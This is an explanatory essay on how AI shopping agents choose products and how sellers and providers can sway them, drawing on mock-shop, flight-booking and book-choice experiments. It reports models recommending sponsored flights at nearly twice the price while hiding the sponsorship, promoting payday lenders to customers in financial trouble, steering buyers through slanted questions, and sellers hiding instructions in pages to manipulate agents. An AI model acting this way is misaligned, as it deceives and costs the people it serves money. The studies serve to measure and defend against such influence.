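A person whose agent sells their bike for $38 normally never learns that another agent would have got $65, so the deal seems fair. Asking owners whether they are satisfied can reveal that a television doesn't work with their console, but it is a poor way to detect an agent that routinely pays 12% too much.

An owner can look for such losses by giving two agents the same instruction, letting only one of them buy, and comparing the results. One comparison is weak evidence because prices for second-hand goods vary so much. Anthropic used 782 deals to estimate its differences of about $2.50, and the margins of error were still roughly $2 in each direction. A household will never make that many purchases, but a consumer organization could send the same few hundred requests to every popular agent and publish what each one paid.

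Prices are much easier to check for new goods. A filter has the same model number in every shop, so the owner can look up the total price elsewhere, including delivery, on the day the agent orders it. If the agent paid $11 and two reputable shops were charging $8, the owner can see without statistics that something is wrong. The owner should repeat the check occasionally without warning the agent.

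A price check can't detect an agent that gets a good price on the wrong product. To catch this, the owner could sometimes ask to see the five best candidates before a purchase, with full descriptions but without the agent's ranking. They should be in random order, since an item's place on a list can affect the choice. When Saracay and colleagues gave their simulated customers complete descriptions and a full set of preferences, the customers picked the right item more often than the agents had ranked it first. If the owner keeps choosing something other than the item the agent ranked first, the instruction probably leaves out something the owner cares about.

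## Choosing between similar products at similar prices

An agent that knows what its owner wants will often find several products that fit. A search for water filters might turn up eight that fit the owner's pitcher, cost within a dollar of each other and have ratings of 4.5 or 4.6 stars. Price and quality then give the agent almost no reason to prefer one, so an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the list, can determine which one it buys.

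An agent that picks the worse of two similar products costs its owner perhaps 50 cents. Sellers have more at stake, because a small detail can win or lose them a large share of their sales. A seller who knows which detail sways agents can also raise the price and still make the sale.

### The logit model

Economists often describe choices like this with the logit model. It gives each option a score, called its utility, which adds up everything that attracts or puts off the buyer. With two options, A and B,

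probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The remaining uncertainty stands for whatever the scores leave out.

Suppose two equally good packs of filters cost $24.00 and $24.50, each extra dollar lowers a pack's score by 0.4, and the top position on the page raises it by 0.8. The top position is then worth 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = $2, four times the difference in price.

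| Order on the page | Lead of the cheaper pack | Chance that the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper pack first | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Cheaper pack second | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 35% |
| No position effect | 0.2 | 55% |

A position effect is a change in how often an agent picks a product, caused only by where the product appears. Here it is 38 percentage points. If the agent sees the packs in random order, it picks the cheaper one 54% of the time on average, close to the 55% it would reach with no position effect.

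The same $2 advantage matters less when the products differ more in price. If the second pack cost $29, the agent would pick the cheaper one 94% of the time when it came first and 77% when it came second. A position effect can also create a price difference, because a seller sure of the top position could charge $26 against the rival's $24 and still make half the sales.

### A shop with randomly arranged shelves

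*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, copied from Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. An AI model received a screenshot and had to pick a good product for a typical person.

For each kind of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also gave some products a "Sponsored" label, an "Overall Pick" label (the shop's recommendation) or a warning that only a few were left. Because they assigned these at random too, differences in the agents' choices show the effect of each change.

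The researchers then fitted a logit model to each agent's choices. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after each improvement without losing sales, according to the October 2025 version of the study.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
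| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are rough because the experiment rarely tested a doubled price. Its random changes kept about 95% of prices between 55% and 182% of the original. But even a much smaller effect would far outweigh the 2% difference between the two filter packs.

The best place on the page also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns, and Gemini tended to choose products on the right. If all eight products were identical and position had no effect, each place would get 12.5% of the sales. By the study's estimates, Sonnet 4 would choose the product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and each of the two in the middle of the top row about 25% of the time.

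A "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. It lowered a 10% chance of being picked to 8.9% with Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini. An "Overall Pick" label raised the same 10% chance to 24%, 20% and 43% respectively. The low-stock warning had little effect or a slightly negative one. Sellers who pay for a placement, though, usually get a better position along with the "Sponsored" label. If the estimates for position and label are combined, a product that moved from the bottom row to the top and gained the label would go from 10% to about 25% with Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini.

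To test whether the models were misreading screenshots, the researchers gave them the products as a plain text list instead. Position still mattered, and Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product when it was listed first as when it was listed last. The labels had even larger effects, with "Overall Pick" raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 56% and 73%.

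The models also made mistakes when one product was plainly better. When one of eight otherwise identical listings cost 1% less, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one 9% of the time. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 higher, Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. In explaining their choices, the models sometimes dismissed the better offer as a display error or expressed a preference for the "standard" price.

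### New versions and better instructions

An owner can't assume that a newer version of a model will fix these problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the 1% discount in 64% of trials, Sonnet 3.7 in 21% and Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. But on the rating test, the failure rate fell from 57% to 7% and then rose to 29%.

While Allouah and colleagues were working on the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the final version favoured the top. A different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories, and a Kenmore product's share of sales in its category fell by about 26 percentage points. With the final version, a place in the top row could offset a price increase of 17% in early August 2025 and about 40% in late September.

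Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, with no statistically significant change for Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Adding that the customer was price-sensitive worked much better. It roughly halved the effect of the top row on these two models' scores and made price count for several times as much. As a result, the price increase that a top-row position could offset fell from about 100% to 11% for Sonnet 4 and 7% for GPT-4.1. The same sentence also eliminated the effect of "Overall Pick" on both models. So an owner gains more from telling the agent what matters to them than from warning it about its biases.

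### Rewriting the description

Sellers can also change what the agent reads. Allouah and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the page and each product's sales, then had it act as a seller's assistant and rewrite one product's description. They told it not to invent features. One rewrite raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Sonnet 4 was the shopping agent, 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.8 when it was Gemini.

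Most rewrites had no measurable effect, but a quarter produced large gains. In one successful rewrite, the assistant described a desk pad as "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" nearer the front of the title. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer and by 5.3 points with Sonnet 4, but hardly changed with Gemini. The pad itself was the same, though a person might also find the new title easier to read.

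Only one seller at a time had this help. The shares add up to 100%, so the eight sellers couldn't all gain by rewriting their descriptions.

### Newer tests

Allouah and colleagues revised their study in December 2025. A poster with the same title by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The main patterns remained. Sponsored products were less likely to be chosen, products the shop recommended were much more likely to be chosen, and the effect of a product's position differed between models.

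In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to choose between two products, either headphones or coffee machines, with matching specifications and ratings. The models picked the first product too often, so the researchers showed each product first in half of the trials. They left one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices. Several of the other models, such as GPT-4o, were already old.

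A product's place on the list seems to affect an agent's choice less when the agent thinks more. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do and were less deterred by a low place on the list. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle. Position affected their choices mainly when the model was set to a low reasoning effort, meaning that it did little thinking before it answered. Position may therefore have only a small effect on what a strong model chooses at high effort. But higher effort costs more, and the company that provides the agent may choose the setting without telling the owner.

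Other researchers are less optimistic about reasoning. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* reports that weak cues that slightly shift people's choices affect models more, and that reasoning models behave more like people only in some configurations. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong biases in shopping agents. These results don't directly contradict Wadi and Ma's, since an agent could resist the order of a list and still overreact to other cues.

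### Taking the first acceptable offer

Some agents hardly compare offers at all. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents contacted restaurants or contractors, whose own agents replied with offers. The order of the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the models accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, and it accepted the third offer in 13% of cases.

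Accepting the first adequate offer is sensible if later offers are no better and waiting has drawbacks, but the agent can't check whether later offers are better without seeing them. This practice also rewards businesses for replying quickly, which does little for a customer who wants a cheap meal.

Giving agents more options made their purchases worse. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the value of what customers got minus the price they paid fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The developers suspect that agents with longer lists contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept early offers from them. An agent buying filters could avoid part of this problem by collecting every offer before comparing them.

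### Familiar brands

A well-known brand name can decide a choice between similar products even more reliably than position. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which three models chose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real, such as CeraVe, and nine were invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Choosing at random, they would have recommended it about 67 times.

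Some of this is reasonable, because a shopper who knows nothing else about ten face creams has grounds to trust the one that millions of people already use, and a name that appears nowhere else could belong to a seller who will be gone next month. The test can't separate this caution from an unjustified bias, and it doesn't measure how much cheaper an unknown brand would have to be to be chosen. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) distinguishes a preference for brands with a large market share from a preference for names the model recognizes, and tests the second by swapping real and invented names on product pages. A small brand with a long history could lose out because of its market share even though the model recognizes its name.

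An older paper, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024), found that GPT-4o and other models tended to associate local brands with negative qualities. The pattern persisted when the phrases "global brand" and "local brand" replaced the brand names, which suggests that models react to more than what they know about particular companies.

The preference can cost owners money, because famous brands often charge more. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who shopped with conversational AI spent more than people who used an ordinary search, without getting better value. Ordinary shop searches tend to put best-selling products first, while the AI drew attention to established brands. The household's written instruction limits this risk by capping the value of the pitcher maker's name at $2.

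### A procedure for near-ties

An agent can handle near-ties in five steps:

1. Fix the criteria before looking at any products. They should include what each preference is worth in dollars and how small a difference counts as a tie, such as 25 cents.
2. Calculate the total cost of each suitable product, including delivery, tax and the likely cost of returns. Divide it by the number of filters in the pack.
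3. If the totals don't settle the choice, compare the remaining products several times in different orders, with labels such as "Sponsored" removed. If the same one wins wherever it appears, buy it.
4. If the winner depends on the order, treat the products as tied. Choose the one with better return terms, or use a random number generator if those are equal too.
5. Log the products, their order in each comparison, their total costs and the reason for the choice.

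The first step matters most when information takes effort to find. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Wadi and Ma in which eight models buying coffee had to request each piece of product information separately. With a vague goal, the models chose the lowest price per weight 89% of the time when requests were free, but only 29% when each request had a simulated cost of $10. They often didn't request the package weight. When the goal specified the lowest price per weight, they chose it 83% of the time despite the cost.

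The second step can change which product is cheaper. Suppose the $24.00 pack of filters costs $6 to return and the $24.50 pack is free to return. If buyers return one order in ten, the first pack costs $24.60 on average, more than the second.

Shuffling removes the advantage of a good position, but it doesn't improve the agent's judgement. In the filter example, an agent that compared the packs 11 times in random order and bought whichever won more often would get the cheaper one only about 61% of the time. Subtracting one price from the other always identifies the cheaper pack, so ordinary code should do that arithmetic first.

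The log needs to include the order in which the products were listed, because shuffling can hide a careless agent. An agent that always takes the first product will choose each of two packs about half the time, which looks like a considered tie. Buecheler and colleagues warn about this mistake in tests of shopping agents. If the log shows that the agent chose the first-listed pack in all eight comparisons, it was probably choosing by position, and the owner has learned nothing about which pack is better.

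Repeating the comparison for every purchase would waste money. If each comparison uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, eight comparisons cost about 48 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, nearly as much as the 50 cents at stake. The agent could use a cheaper model, or run the test once for each kind of product and repeat it when the provider updates the model. Near-ties between televisions can involve much larger sums, so 48 cents would be a small expense by comparison.

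### When many agents choose alike

Suppose 1,000 households each buy one of two equally good filters at the same price. If each household flips a coin, each seller gets about 500 sales. If all the households use the same agent and it always breaks the tie the same way, one seller gets 1,000 sales and the other gets none. An update to the model could reverse the result overnight, even if neither seller had changed anything.

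Real agents fall between these extremes. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Some staplers, including the Amazon Basics one, never sold. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, reports that three Claude models chose from the same 20 products 1,980 times and never agreed on a favourite. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found more overlap. When one agent picked a product, at least one other agent picked it too 73% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). That figure depends partly on how many agents were compared, since each one adds another chance of a match. Specific customer needs changed some of the choices, so agents that know their owners well will probably spread their purchases across more products.

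Educating Silicon's *Selling to Agents* points out that sellers also have time to discover an agent's odd preferences and cater to them, because the model stays the same between releases. The essay says agents probably lack curiosity and will stick to products they saw in training, which would make it hard to launch a new brand. The evidence is mixed, since the essay also reports that Claude 4.6 models chose newer software tools more often than earlier Claude models did. It adds that ordinary search engines already send many shoppers to the same few products.

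A position effect also weakens the reward for cutting prices. In the filter example, a seller in second place who charges the same as the first gets 31% of the sales. Cutting the price by 50 cents raises this to only 35%, whereas moving to first place at the old price raises it to 69%. The seller would do better to spend the money on getting a higher position. The problem is even worse in the market modeled in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), where position counts for more than eight times as much as the usual differences in price and quality. But some of the model's assumptions come from the mock-shop study, so it isn't independent evidence that real markets work this way.

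If agents broke true ties at random, their owners would lose nothing and equally good sellers would share the sales. A seller could then gain more sales by lowering its price enough to end the tie.

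## What advertising does to an agent's choice

A seller whose water filter ties with others can try to win the sale by cutting its price or by advertising. Economists have four explanations of why advertising works on people, and some don't hold when the buyer is software spending someone else's money.

### Four explanations of advertising

The simplest explanation of how adverts work is that they tell people that a product exists, what it costs and what it does. An agent can use these facts as well as a person can, but it can also look most of them up, so an advert adds little unless the product is new or hard to find.

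Adverts may also signal quality even when they contain no facts, as the economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s. Buyers can check some qualities before they pay, such as whether a filter fits the pitcher. They learn others only by using the product, such as how the water tastes after six weeks. Any seller can claim that the water will taste wonderful, but spending heavily to advertise that claim pays off mainly for sellers whose customers buy again. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a formal model of this idea in 1986.

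Suppose a seller spends $10 on adverts for each new customer and earns $4 on each filter. Satisfied customers buy six filters in the first year, and disappointed customers stop after one filter.

first-year profit per new customer = $4 × filters bought − $10

The seller of a good filter makes $14 per new customer, and the seller of a bad one loses $6. A buyer who sees heavy advertising can therefore infer that the filter is good, even if the advert shows only a waterfall.

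A less flattering view of advertising is that it persuades people to want a product without giving them any reason to think it is better. Several experiments described below suggest that this kind of persuasion can affect software too.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1993 that adverts can make a product more enjoyable. A running shoe may be more fun to wear for someone who has seen a famous athlete in it. The agent doesn't wear the shoe, so showing the advert to the agent doesn't make the shoe more enjoyable. Showing it to the owner still works, and the agent should treat the owner's fondness for the brand like any other preference.

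### Should an agent break ties by advertising?

Someone who takes Nelson's argument seriously might tell an agent to choose the more heavily advertised of two products that otherwise seem equal. The owner loses nothing if the products really are equal, and if they differ in some way the agent can't see, the advertising spending may point to the better one.

Heavy advertising isn't always a sign of quality, though. A bad filter that costs $1 to make and sells for $12 earns $11 even if the buyer never comes back, so its seller can also afford $10 of adverts. In that case, the advertising shows only that the seller has a large markup. Advertising signals quality when buyers can't judge a product beforehand, find out soon afterwards whether it is good, and buy again only if they are satisfied. The first sale must also earn less than the adverts cost. Coffee and soap meet these conditions fairly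 well, but televisions don't, because few households buy another one soon. When an agent can check the specifications itself, as with a charging cable, advertising adds cost without signalling quality.

The agent would also have to know how much the seller spent. People who see a television campaign know that it was expensive. An agent sees a single sponsored link, which may cost the seller nothing until someone clicks. A high bid for that link shows that the seller expects to earn a lot per click, either from loyal customers or from a high price. The seller may also be wrong, like the agent-run businesses that spent about $145 per customer on adverts and lost money.

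If many agents followed the rule, sellers would exploit it. Suppose 1,000 agents choose between two equally good filters, and each sale brings the seller $4. Whoever spends more on adverts wins $4,000, so each seller has a reason to outspend the other until most of that money is gone. The households get no better a filter, and the sellers will try to recover the cost through higher prices. If the agents instead responded to every cent of price difference, the sellers would compete by cutting prices, which would save the households money.

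Records of returns and repeat orders are usually better evidence of quality than advertising. Suppose customers return 3% of one filter and 9% of another. After 1,000 orders of each, a company that supplies agents to many households would see about 30 returns against 90, a difference that chance would almost never produce. After 20 orders of each, it would expect about one return against two and learn almost nothing. Return records also miss faults that appear late, and sellers can buy fake reviews. So advertising may still be weak evidence of quality for a new product that people buy repeatedly. Even then, a long money-back guarantee is a better signal, because it costs the seller more if the product is bad and gives the owner a refund.

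Past advertising may affect an agent's choice even if the agent ignores every advert. Years of campaigns leave behind articles, reviews and forum posts that models are trained on, and an agent can't easily tell how much of a brand's good reputation came from advertising. *Incumbent Advantage* used skincare because customers can't easily judge it before buying, and the models it tested always preferred the real brand to invented ones.

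### Adverts on the pages an agent reads

Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, tested whether agents notice adverts. They built a hotel-booking site with a banner and sponsored listings, and gave agents ten requests, mostly for romantic holidays, ten times each. GPT-4o completed 84 bookings, 56 of them through the banner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 51 of its 70 bookings that way, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 29 of its 43.

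These figures probably overstate the banner's effect. It promoted a romantic hotel in Paris, which suited most of the requests, so the agents might have booked that hotel anyway, and there was no advert-free version of the site for comparison. When the request was for a cheap holiday, the agents nearly always booked a €139 hotel instead. The banner's format also mattered, but its effect varied by model. When the researchers replaced the banner's text with a picture, GPT-4o's clicks on it fell from 59 to 18, while Gemini's rose from 29 to 47.

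*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the same models used a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. It reports that the agents never scrolled past the second screen and ignored banners at the side of the page unless the page's code contained a separate button. When the agents had to buy a subscription to enter a prize draw, GPT-4o and Claude bought one every time and Gemini did so in 70% of trials. The request included invented card details, which an agent could have read as permission to pay. All these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

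Adverts can also reach an agent that never opens a web page. Cendyne (2025), in *Advertising to Agents*, imagines someone asking a voice assistant for tacos. The assistant recommends a restaurant that paid to appear in its search results and leaves out a cheaper one with equally good ratings. The customer hears only the restaurant's name, with no label marking it as an advert.

By November 2026, advertising to agents through the tools they call was possible but rare. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and answers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of adverts on 579 of them, or 0.57%. They couldn't examine servers that require a login, so the true share may be higher.

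The adverts they did find were hard to recognize. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. EasyList, which advert blockers use, matched 4.5% of the links. Most of the adverts seem to have been affiliate links, which pay a commission to whoever runs the tool. Queries that showed an intention to buy returned noticeably different adverts from other queries on the same subject.

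US and EU rules require clear disclosure, but they are written for a customer who sees the label next to the advert. When an agent does the shopping, the label is text that the model reads and can leave out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP mark each paid item in a separate field, which the owner's app could display regardless of what the model writes.

### Text written for agents

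Sellers can also influence agents without buying adverts, by changing how they describe their products. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of listings for software tools, such as weather services, and had them choose one from each pair. Some listings contained praise that nobody could check, such as claims that the tool was "world-class" or popular with developers. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification, such as a forecast's resolution, had only about as much effect as a single superlative.

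Some of the choices were plainly wrong. For a task that needed 15 web sources, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool limited to five in 8% of trials without praise and 68% with it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, so it mainly interfered with comparing numbers. These are small models choosing software, but they responded to praise as the persuasion theory predicts.

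Labels and warnings helped unevenly. In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, a much larger effect than in the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues. A general warning about commercial partners affected only one model. Listing the tools' limits in separate fields and removing the sales text worked better. Together, these changes raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88% when the deciding limit was a number.

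Rewriting a listing has a smaller effect when the products differ more. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,746 detailed shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. One model rewrote a listing, and five others ranked the ten products before and after the change. On average, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the rewritten product slightly more than half a place higher, while GPT-4o-mini ranked it about a third of a place lower.

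Popular advice for sellers did badly as well. The researchers tried fifteen writing rules with GPT-4.1, such as adopting an authoritative tone or adding a list of questions and answers. Eleven did worse than simply asking for a description that an AI would rank higher. The researchers also refined instructions for rewriting descriptions by trial and error. These did much better, and they ended up similar even when they started from different rules. A seller who can run thousands of tests may therefore gain more than one who follows a marketing guide.

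The gap between 43 points and half a place probably reflects how much other information the models had. Wang's listings were nearly identical apart from the praise, whereas the Amazon products differed in many ways. If so, flattering text is most likely to change an agent's choice when products are nearly equal, which is also when the change harms a household least. The harm is greater if an invented claim makes a worse product look equal. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested false appeals to authority and similar additions to inferior options, and found that they sometimes misled even highly capable models.

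Some sellers go further and hide instructions to the agent in a page, which is an attack on the software. Bagga and colleagues found that telling the ranking model to flag misleading or manipulative descriptions hurt sellers who manipulated openly. Their test covered only rankings, so an agent that can spend money needs stronger protection, such as a payment limit that no text on a page can change.

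An agent's praise for a product is also a poor predictor of whether it will buy it. In *How to Win Friends and Influence Non-People*, Liss describes sending an agent to advertise a joke product on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Dozens of agents praised the idea, but most did nothing further.

### Articles that pay a commission

In the invented example, the household's writing agent runs a site about kitchen equipment that earns a $2 commission when a reader buys something. The same household's shopping agent reads sites like that one before it orders a filter.

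Suppose two water filters are equally good, but one maker pays a $3 commission and the other pays $1. Ten agents, each told to earn as much as it can, write articles called "The best water filters". All ten may put the filter with the higher commission first, without writing anything false. A shopping agent that reads these articles on ten websites could take them for independent opinions, even though their rankings reflect only which maker pays more.

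One owner can run many websites under invented authors' names, as He and Govindan found, so counting websites doesn't solve the problem. A shopping agent should look for evidence that a writer couldn't have copied from the maker, such as a measurement or a photograph of the filter after two months of use. It should also check whether the article's links pay a commission. A recommendation that earns a commission can still be right, but the agent shouldn't treat ten articles with the same incentive as ten independent recommendations.

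The experiments above tested edits to product listings, not reviews, so none of them measured how much such articles change what agents buy. Reviews could have a stronger effect because they look independent, or a weaker one because an agent can compare several of them.

### Payment to the company behind the agent

The most direct way to influence an agent is to pay the company that supplies it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether an agent recommends an airline because it suits the customer or because the agent's supplier "gets a kickback for every mention".

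The main assistants had different advertising policies in 2026. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January and promised that they wouldn't influence its answers. Within six weeks they were reportedly earning about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). An audit that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found the adverts below ChatGPT's answer, separate from its text. Google has shown adverts in AI Overviews, its search summaries, on desktop computers since May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by that December. Amazon's assistant includes sponsored products among its recommendations. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of adverts. The search company Perplexity tried selling the follow-up questions it suggests to users, but has reportedly phased this out, according to *Generative AI Advertising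 as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

An advert below the answer works only if somebody reads the answer, and nobody does when an agent buys under a standing instruction. The provider then has to charge the owner, charge the sellers or do without the income. If a household buys $6,000 of goods a year through its agent, a $20 monthly subscription earns the provider $240, while a 5% commission earns it $300. If every seller paid the same rate, the provider would have no reason to favour one over another at the same price, though it would still gain from more expensive products and unnecessary purchases. If one seller offered 10%, the provider would have a reason to steer the household toward that seller.

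### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handle such a conflict by having each act as an assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour a few sponsoring airlines but didn't require it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

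Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book a flight on a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 did so in over 90% of trials when it reasoned before answering. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out its price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stops, so an owner who checked those facts would not discover an undisclosed sponsorship.

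Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by almost 80. When the sponsors were payday lenders and the customer was in financial trouble, both OpenAI models promoted a lender in every one of 200 trials.

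These experiments measure how far models resist a mild commercial instruction. They don't show that any provider gives its assistant such an instruction, and a determined provider could write a stricter one. Telling the model to serve the customer isn't a reliable remedy. In Maier and colleagues' tests, it lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer.

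### Two thousand people choosing books

Unlike the flight experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied human customers. The researchers recruited 2,012 people who regularly read eBooks and let each choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly chose one book in five at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, under four arrangements.

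| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that promotes them but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

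Random choice would have produced about 20%, so chatting with a model made little difference until the model had instructions to sell. The warning and labels reduced its success by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive, but still far more persuasive than a good position on the search page.

The models praised the sponsored books, but conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored choice when the model also made the alternatives sound worse, by attaching warnings to them or describing them in a flat sentence. The researchers didn't control which techniques the models used, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that an owner should pay attention to how an agent describes the products it rejects.

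Participants could then keep the book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the model had promoted books. So people weren't obviously unhappy with the books the models had promoted. But the books were free, and one popular novel may be nearly as good as another, whereas someone who bought a television that didn't fit the room would lose more money.

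### Questions that favour the sponsor

An agent can also steer its owner by choosing what to ask. Li (2026) simulated this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with pairs of products that differed in price and in two of three features. One model asked the simulated buyer a single question about which of two features mattered more. A separate model, which wasn't told who the sponsor was, then used the answer to choose a product.

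In one example, headphones A score 4 out of 10 for comfort and 9 for another feature, headphones B score 10 and 4, and their batteries are equally good. The agent asks whether the buyer cares more about comfort or battery life. A buyer who cares most about comfort answers "comfort", and so does a buyer who cares most about the feature the agent didn't mention. Both get headphones B, which are right for only the first buyer. The two conversations are identical, so a reader couldn't tell which buyer the agent misled.

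Across 40 cases, a model's neutral questions led to the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the model was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should remain helpful, the results did not change. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength but not the rival's raised the figure to 70%. Compared with neutral questions, that instruction made the outcome worse for the buyer in 12 cases and better in none.

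The headphone example shows that questions can steer a shopper even when the answers are honest and the final choice is sensible. The simulation can't show that real assistants do this, because the harmful questions came from an explicit order to mislead. It also can't show how much real shoppers would lose, because Li invented the buyers' preferences and built all the product pairs from the same template. Real customers might also mention the missing feature unprompted or ask their own questions.

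### Competing on fit or paying for access

Rothschild suggests in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that sellers who no longer need to catch people's attention could spend their advertising money on better products that match what customers want, and on proving their quality. The bad outcome is that they pay for preferred access to agents instead, whether or not the product suits the customer.

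The hopeful view holds only if agents give more weight to how well a product fits the buyer than to how well its sales text is written, and Wang's small models didn't. That weakness looks at least partly fixable. Removing the sales text helped both models, and listing the facts in separate fields cut the effect of praise by about two thirds in one model but not in the other. Paid access is harder to fix with better models, because a more capable agent can also be better at selling on its provider's behalf, so much depends on who pays for the agent.

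Even an agent with no sponsor doesn't guarantee low prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with products of high, middle and low quality. A shop sells two of them, and people who compare the two themselves give too much weight to whichever feature stands out. An agent considers all three and always picks the best for its owner. If the shop sells the high- and middle-quality products, their prices can rise after shoppers start using agents. Human shoppers had undervalued the difference in quality, which kept prices down, but agents give it full weight, so sellers can charge for it. This happens only when the low-quality product is a poor substitute for the others. If the shop sells a different pair, both the shop and its customers as a group can gain from the agent. The model is theoretical, but it gives a reason to judge agents by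 what their owners pay as well as by how well the product suits them.

### Checks an owner can make

Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that a customer could add to a conversation with a sponsored assistant. The most effective one asked for a neutral table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% with the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero with the two OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser cut the rate only to about 20% with the open-weight models.

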